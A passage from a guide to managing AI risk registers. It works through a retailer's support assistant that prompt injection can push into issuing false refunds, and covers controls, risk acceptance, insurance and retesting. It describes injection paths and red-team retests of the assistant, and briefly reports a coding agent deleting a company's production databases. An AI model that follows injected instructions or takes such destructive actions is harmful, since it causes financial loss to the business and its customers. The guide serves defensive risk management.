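The expected loss is $36,000 a year whether or not the applications share a supplier, but sharing one makes a very large loss more likely. With twelve unrelated suppliers, the retailer would have a 72% chance of at least one $30,000 outage in a year and almost no chance of twelve on the same day. With one supplier, it has a 10% chance of losing $360,000 at once. That loss could be higher, because all twelve applications may need the same staff to take over their work.

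The retailer should therefore group entries by shared causes before it removes the small ones. The detail record's dependencies field can hold the supplier, the model and its version. The retailer could also search that field to find which applications to retest if a new version of the model is easier to fool.

NIST's sample enterprise register has a similar entry, for a security event at a partner that causes data loss or an outage. It lists a low financial impact but high impacts on reputation and the organisation's mission, and its owner works in procurement. Procurement is a sensible owner for the retailer's supplier entry too, since no single application team can negotiate the contract or choose a second supplier for the company.

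The organization then condenses the enterprise register into an enterprise risk profile, a ranked list of the most important risks. The profile might include the supplier that the twelve application teams share, but it would not include the teams themselves.

### COMPASS, a ready-made spreadsheet

An organisation can start its worksheet from COMPASS, a Google Sheets template available on OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0* page with a guide and a training video. The template collects threats, vulnerabilities, defences and mitigations in one dashboard. It covers attackers who use AI as well as the organisation's own AI systems, including proposed projects.

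According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, COMPASS scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and lets users adapt the scoring. The retailer could copy both scores into the register's matching fields after checking that the levels mean the same thing, since an impact score of 4 in COMPASS does not necessarily mean a loss of $500,000 or more. OWASP describes COMPASS as a tool for quick prioritisation, but its description includes no test results on whether users find more risks or rate them more consistently.

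### Singapore's framework for AI agents

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built a more detailed system, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. It starts from what an agent can do, such as make payments, send official messages or run code (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*). A list of capabilities should stay useful for longer than a list of tools, because tools change often and one tool may allow many actions.

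Each risk in the framework combines three things:

- an element of the system, which is a component (such as the model), a design choice (such as access rights) or a capability;
- a way of failing, such as poor performance by the agent, manipulation from outside or a faulty tool;
- a harm, such as a data breach or false information.

The draft register lists 46 risks and 88 controls. For the support assistant, the ability to carry out business transactions would bring in the risks of transactions outside the approved limits and leaked payment credentials. The suggested controls include a separate program that executes the transactions an agent proposes, which is close to the check missing in Gap A.

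This "risk register" is a reference list for all of an organisation's agents, whereas NIST's register records decisions. Some of its entries are also gaps in controls. Risk 7 is a lack of checks on input to tools, much like Gap A, and risk 17 is late detection because of limited monitoring, much like Gap B. Copying such entries into the company register would produce the list of missing controls that NIST's guidance is meant to prevent.

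A team selects the risks that matter for one system by scoring each from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, and risks that reach both minimums need controls. In one invented example, the minimums for a research agent are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so it needs controls.

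Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can exclude a severe risk because its likelihood is too low. Under the research agent's minimums, the retailer's data leak, with impact 4 and likelihood 3, would need no controls. A minimum for the combined score, or a rule that keeps every risk with an impact of 4 or more, would avoid this.

The scores can also hide controls that matter. In the same example, the likelihood of using a compromised model is 1 because the agent uses only verified models from trusted providers. This low score puts the risk below the minimum, so it drops off the list. If someone later switched to an unverified model, nothing on the list would indicate the increased risk. An entry that records both inherent and current risk would show that the low score depends on a control.

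The worked example is also inconsistent. According to the main text, 38 risks are applicable and ten are relevant. Two of those ten are numbered 53 and 54, but the register ends at 46. The appendix has ratings for only 27 different risks, one of them rated twice with different scores, and lists nine as relevant. Only three risks are relevant in both the main text and the appendix. The main text may refer to an older version of the register, which would be a reason to record the list's version in each entry. Khoo and colleagues state that the framework has had "no empirical evaluation yet".

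### ARCvisor and its pilot study

*ARCvisor*, by Foo, Khoo and Lee, describes an open-source web tool of the same name that applies the framework. The user fills in a form about the system or links to its code, and a language model suggests which capabilities the system has. The tool looks up the matching risks, and another model gives each one a likelihood, an impact and a reason. The user reviews and edits these, sets the minimum scores, and marks the suggested controls as implemented or planned. The user then describes the remaining risk and exports a report.

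Each risk and each control has an ID number, and the links between them are many-to-many, so one control can appear under several risks. The retailer needs the same structure for Gap B. When the central team updates the list, later assessments use the new version automatically.

Users also need to avoid counting a control twice here. The form asks about existing human checks before the model suggests scores, so if the retailer mentions there that staff approve refunds above $200, the suggested scores may already reflect it. The retailer can still mark the approval step as an implemented control later, but should not lower the score for it again.

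The only published evaluation of ARCvisor is a small pilot inside GovTech. People from governance and engineering teams used it on real agents the agency was considering, then answered a survey. They gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment. One said it had missed a capability of his system.

Foo and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but do not say how many people took part. The participants estimated the time savings themselves, and the accuracy score reflects their opinion of the output, not a comparison with an independent assessment. The survey also asked whether the tool had found all the obvious risks, but the paper gives no score for that question.

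The paper says that the pilot demonstrated consistency, but none of the listed measures tests it. A test would need several teams to assess the same systems separately, some with ARCvisor and some by hand. Teams using the tool could agree just because they all accepted the model's suggested scores, so they should write down their own scores before seeing its suggestions.

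## Who decides what happens to an entry, and when must it be revised?

The refund entry proposes to mitigate the fraud and names Marta Lind, the head of payments, as its owner. Someone with enough authority still has to approve that response or choose another. In *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a NIST guide, the risk owner considers four responses in this order:

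- Accept: live with the risk and keep watching it. The retailer accepts that outsiders can extract the assistant's system prompt, because it contains no secrets.
- Avoid: stop the activity that causes the risk. The retailer switches off the assistant's email tool.
- Transfer: share the financial loss with another party, through insurance against fraud or a contract with the model supplier.
- Mitigate: add controls that lower the likelihood or the impact, such as a check on who owns an order.

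The table compares their costs for refund fraud. It spreads the $40,000 for the refund checks over four years. For illustration, it assumes that without the refund tool, staff would handle 100 small refunds a day at six minutes each, and that an insurer would charge $30,000 a year to cover up to $100,000 per campaign.

| Response | Cost per year | Expected loss per year | Total per year | Retailer's loss from one campaign |
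|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $0 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| Transfer to an insurer | $30,000 | $110,000 | $140,000 | $220,000 |
| Avoid by switching off the refund tool | $109,500 | $0 | $109,500 | $0 |
| Mitigate with refund checks only | $10,000 | $32,000 | $42,000 | $320,000 |
| Mitigate with refund checks and monitoring | $70,000 | $3,000 | $73,000 | $30,000 |

Refund checks alone have the lowest total, but a campaign that got past them would still cost $320,000, because nobody would notice it any sooner. The retailer's target is at most $50,000 per campaign. Only switching off the tool or combining the checks with monitoring meets it, and the combination is cheaper.

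The insurance figures assume that the insurer pays every claim. If it paid none, the total would be $190,000 a year. On average, the premium is worth paying only if a claim has more than a 60% chance of success.

### The owner of the risk and the engineer who closes the gap

Lind is responsible for the refund risk. The engineer who builds the refund check is an action owner, NIST's term for the person responsible for such a task. The engineer's task ends when the check goes live, but Lind still has to find out whether false refunds have stopped. She therefore needs the authority to pay for a second fix or switch off the refund tool. The retailer still owns the risk even if the model supplier owns a control.

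Some decisions should go to someone more senior than the risk owner. Quinn and colleagues call this elevation and give the example of any risk with an exposure above $1 million. Under that rule, Tomas Adeyemi, the head of customer service, could not decide alone about the data leak, which has an expected loss of $1.9 million a year. Lind could decide alone about refund fraud if the rule applies to its expected loss of $160,000 a year, but not if it applies to its worst case of $1.86 million. The rule should therefore specify which figure to use.

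Escalation means bringing a risk to senior leaders when the risk crosses a threshold. For example, a company might escalate a risk that has gone without adequate treatment for more than two financial periods.

### Appetite, tolerance and acceptance

Risk appetite is a broad statement of how much risk leaders will take to achieve their aims. Risk tolerance turns that statement into measurable limits. The retailer's appetite might be "we accept small refund losses in return for fast service, but we do not put customers in danger". Its tolerance for refund fraud would then be the target in the register, which is $50,000 per campaign and $10,000 a year.

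Company policy should also define who may accept which risks. The retailer could let risk owners accept low risks, require the finance director's approval for medium ones, and reserve high and critical ones for the executive committee. Nobody can accept a risk that the law forbids. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a manager who considers storing customers' pharmacy records on an unencrypted laptop a low risk, although privacy rules prohibit it.

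A company also implicitly accepts any risk it leaves untreated. Quinn and colleagues observe that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know which risks lower levels of management were accepting. If the refund checks take three months to build, the retailer accepts the fraud risk for those three months, and someone should sign off on that.

The acceptance needs a reason, so that a later reader can tell whether that reason still holds. It also needs a limit on the loss and an expiry date, because the assistant and its attackers will change. NIST's sample acceptance, for a computer that might be stolen from a reception area, refers to a signed and dated memo but gives no expiry date.

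For the refund tool, the reason depends on an interim control. With no new control, the expected loss is about $440 a day, so switching the tool off for $300 a day would be cheaper. If the payment system releases no more than $4,000 a day without approval, a thirty-day campaign costs at most $140,000, including the response, and the expected loss falls to about $190 a day. Keeping the tool on is then reasonable, and the record could read:

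> Until 31 March 2027, the finance director accepts a loss of up to $140,000 from one fraud campaign, because the refund checks are not ready and switching off the tool would cost more than the expected loss. The $140,000 figure is based on the assumption that the payment system releases at most $4,000 a day without approval and that the accounts team finds the fraud within 30 days. The acceptance ends early if anyone raises the daily limit or confirms a false refund.

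### How much an insurer would pay

Liability policies used to cover many AI losses because they did not exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard US policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

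Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that it was not yet clear how many insurers would adopt the exclusions, and that there was no leading court case on how to interpret them. It also described a wider exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to directors' liability, professional errors and similar cover, and extends to a company's own AI policies and procedures. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

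These exclusions mainly affect claims that other people bring against the company. Refund fraud takes the retailer's own money, so cyber and crime insurance matter more. Leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, according to the Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But a programme with $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

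Cyber policies also tend to assume that an intruder caused the loss. Infosecurity Magazine describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent using valid credentials deleted PocketOS's production databases in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026* makes the same point about an agent that authorises a wrong payment. However, the insurer Coalition advertises that it covers losses from an agent's autonomous actions, including an accidentally deleted database. In August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policies, including whether a rogue agent counts as a cyber criminal (Cyber Daily, 2026, *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents*).

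The retailer's case falls between these examples. There is an attacker but arguably no break-in, because anyone may open a ticket and the assistant pays with its own credentials. A crime policy might cover the loss when an employee obeys a forged instruction, but here the fraudster deceives a model. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) warns that terms such as "computer fraud" and "fraudulent instruction" cause confusion even when the victim is an employee.

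*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material. Of the 461 combinations with a discernible position, 52.7% were explicitly covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded. Cover can be unclear because of questions such as whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access.

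Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they call the resulting 52.7% an upper bound. It does not measure the chance that a claim succeeds. The choice of products also raises the figure, since 14 of the 26 were products or endorsements sold as AI cover.

Two of the study's findings are more useful to the retailer. First, no insurance product explicitly covered the lethal trifecta of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send that data out. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance. Second, no product covered the combined losses of many insured companies when one model supplier fails. Infosecurity Magazine adds that some insurers exclude such events, so companies may have the least insurance for their largest loss.

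The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy would cover the refund scenario. It can then lower the financial impact in the register by the amount the insurer confirms, after accounting for the deductible and any reduced cap on AI-related claims. Insurance doesn't change the mitigation status, because the attack is as easy as before. It also can't restore customers' trust or protect someone whose address has leaked.

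### What a model supplier's contract covers

When an agent causes a loss, the business may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the business gave the agent too much access (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). In the refund scenario, the developer would have a strong case because the retailer left Gap A open.

A supplier may owe little even when it is at fault. For example, according to the contract tracker ConductAtlas, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses, with some exceptions, and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer bought its model on these terms for $8,000 a month, the limit would be $96,000. That is 30% of the loss from one fraud campaign and about 2.5% of the estimated $3.8 million loss from a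 large data leak.

ConductAtlas also describes Anthropic's right to suspend access without liability, and mutual protection against intellectual property claims, which does not help with refund fraud. The analysis covers terms effective from 17 June 2025. Other suppliers' terms may differ, and a large customer may be able to negotiate, so the register should cite the contract the retailer signed.

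### What the rules require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document a risk management process and keep it up to date throughout the system's life. The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, must be acceptable, so a provider can't accept small risks one by one without also considering them together.

High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. A shop's support assistant would not normally be high-risk, but the shop's hiring software might be. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. An entry that cites Article 9 should include the start date in force and the date someone checked it.

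ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI, dates from December 2025. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Under the standard, developers who find a threat they cannot resolve must tell the organisation that operates the system, which must then tell its users. Prompt injection is likely to be one such threat. The retailer should keep its supplier's warning in the risk detail record, along with what it told customers and staff.

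Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The retailer could meet the expectation about remaining risk with a signed acceptance like the one above.

### Events that reopen an entry

An annual review is too infrequent for software that may change every week. Each entry should list the events that require a review before the scheduled date.

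| Event | What it can change | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often attacks succeed, and how the assistant uses its tools | Repeats the attack tests before switching |
| New tool or data source | The possible harms, or the paths by which an attacker's text arrives | Writes new scenarios and checks the old ones |
| Wider permissions | The largest possible loss | Recalculates the impact before approving the change |
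| Failed test | The mitigation status | Corrects the status the same day |
| Incident or near miss | Likelihood, loss and detection time | Replaces estimates with measured values |
| Supplier change | Data storage, logging, liability and test evidence | Obtains new evidence and reads the new contract |

A small change in settings can have a large effect on a risk, even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. Suppose that, before the refund checks exist, someone raises the approval threshold from $200 to $500 to save staff time. Fifty false refunds a day would then cost $25,000, and a thirty-day campaign would cost $770,000, including the response. The impact would rise from moderate to high, and the exposure rating from 9 (medium) to 12 (high).

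### When the model changes

A new model invalidates any evidence that depended on the old model's behaviour, such as attack success rates and tests of the system prompt. Resistance to attack can rise or fall with the change, as the contrasting results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggest.

Evidence about the surrounding software stays valid longer. The refund software looks up an order's owner the same way whichever model makes the request. Someone should still repeat the test, because the new model may fill in the request differently and expose a bug.

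An entry can be marked "mitigated" only if the version now in use has been tested. If the retailer switches models before testing, the refund entry drops to "partially mitigated" until the test is done. The retailer can avoid this by testing the new model on a copy of the assistant while customers still use the old one. That works only if the supplier lets the retailer stay on a fixed version and gives notice before withdrawing it. ETSI's standard supports this approach, stating that developers should treat a major update as a new version, test it again, and help operators evaluate the change.

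A small retest can miss a real decline in resistance. Suppose 2 out of 200 attacks succeeded against the old model and 6 out of 200 succeed against the new one. The measured rate has tripled, but if the models were equally resistant, a difference at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time. The retailer would need many more attempts to tell whether the new model is less resistant. Rules in the refund software make any difference between the models matter less.

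### Warning signs with thresholds

Some changes are not announced, so the retailer also needs measurements that reveal them, which NIST calls key risk indicators. A leading indicator warns before a limit is broken, and a lagging one shows that something has already gone wrong. In NIST's example, critical software patches must be in place within 14 days, and the warning comes at 10 days.

The retailer can derive its limits from its tolerance. A tolerance of $50,000 per campaign gives staff three days to stop a fraud, so the warning should come after two days. The other values here are illustrative.

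| Indicator | Warning | Limit | Action at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until staff stop a planted test refund | 2 days | 3 days | Lind reopens the entry |
| Refunds issued by the assistant in one day | 130 | 200 | The payment system holds further refunds for approval |
| Refund requests refused by the software in one day | 5 | 20 | Staff look for an attack and block its source |
| Days since the last attack test | 75 | 90 | The status drops to "partially mitigated" |
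| Confirmed false refunds in 12 months | $5,000 | $10,000 | The finance director reviews the acceptance |

Each threshold needs to be checked against the fraud it is meant to catch. Suppose the assistant normally issues about 100 refunds a day, each independent of the others. Random variation would push the total above a warning threshold of 130 less than once a year. A fraudster who added 50 refunds a day would trigger the warning on about 95% of days. One who added only ten a day would trigger it on about one day in 35, and the retailer would have lost around $70,000 by then.

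The daily count therefore isn't enough to enforce the $50,000 limit. Staff also need to review individual tool calls, and the threshold has to be higher in the weeks after the holidays, when legitimate refunds increase.

### A new edition of the OWASP list

A new general ranking of risks is no reason for the retailer to change its own rating. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises organisations to reset their risk registers to follow the order of OWASP's 2026 list. Doing so would move part of Gap A down, because improper output handling, which covers unchecked refund requests, fell from fifth place in 2025 to tenth. But the retailer's refund software has not changed, and a fraud campaign would still cost $320,000.

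The new edition is still a good reason to review the worksheet. The assessor should update the OWASP numbers and look for threats that the wider definitions now cover. For example, the retailer may never have considered instructions hidden in a customer's photo of a damaged product. If the assistant can read images, such photos are a new path to the refund tool and need testing. The ratings should change only if the assessor finds something new about the system.

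The new order may be more useful to an organisation with no assessment of its own. It could start by examining the first few risks, then replace the general order with its own ratings.

### The refund entry from opening to closure

The table follows the refund entry through an illustrative schedule.

| Date | Event | Mitigation status | Loss per campaign | Expected annual loss | Exposure rating |
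|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Lind opens the entry | Partially mitigated | $320,000 | $160,000 | 9, medium |
| 14 December | The $4,000 daily limit takes effect | Partially mitigated | $140,000 | $70,000 | 9, medium |
| 1 February 2027 | Refund checks and monitoring go live | Partially mitigated | $140,000 | $70,000 | 9, medium |
| 15 February | The first retest fails | Partially mitigated | $140,000 | $70,000 | 9, medium |
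| 8 March | The second retest passes | Mitigated | $30,000 | $3,000 | 4, low |

The daily limit more than halves the expected loss, but the exposure rating stays at 9 because the loss falls within the moderate band with or without the limit. A manager who saw only the rating would think the limit had no effect. The launch on 1 February does not change any of the figures, because nobody has tested the new controls yet.

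In the first retest, the testers obtain refunds on other customers' orders because the refund software takes the customer's identity from the model. A planted refund also goes unnoticed for three days because alerts go to a shared mailbox that few people read.

The engineers then require customers to log in before requesting a refund, and the software takes each customer's identity from the login. Alerts now go to whoever is on duty.

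In the second retest, the testers make 50 attempts through each of the four paths: the chat, old tickets, order records and help pages. All 200 attempts fail, and staff stop a planted refund within a day. The testers also confirm that honest customers still get their refunds, because Quinn and colleagues warn that a response to one risk can create new ones.

Zero successes in 200 attempts would, by itself, show only that the success rate is probably below 1.5%. The stronger evidence is that the software refused every false request for reasons that rewording the attack can't change. The estimate of one campaign in ten years is still the fraud team's judgment.

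The login requirement, full logging and strong mitigation together also lower the technical score (AIVSS) from 7.0 to 4.8. Lind signs for the remaining risk, which is now low enough for her to accept, and the retailer removes the $4,000 daily limit.

The engineers can now close their tasks, but the entry should stay open as an accepted risk because the assistant can still pay out money. Quinn and colleagues advise continuing to monitor accepted risks.

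A period without successful campaigns is weak evidence for closing an entry. Even if the controls had no effect and campaigns still succeeded once every two years on average, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no successes in six months. It would take about six years without a successful campaign to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, and about thirty to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one every ten years.

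The retailer can close the entry at once if it permanently removes the refund tool and a test confirms that the assistant has no other way to pay. Otherwise, Quinn and colleagues look for mitigation "demonstrated over time", with data where possible. For the retailer, that could mean a full year, including the weeks after the holidays, in which:

- every scheduled attack test failed on the version then in use
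- the logs showed the software refusing false requests on live traffic
- staff stopped every planted refund within three days
- confirmed losses stayed below $10,000
- no change to the assistant was still awaiting a retest.

Lind would then propose archiving the entry, and someone who did not build the controls would check the evidence. The archived entry should keep its list of events that would reopen it. For example, the same fraud could return in another form if the assistant later gains a tool for issuing store credit.
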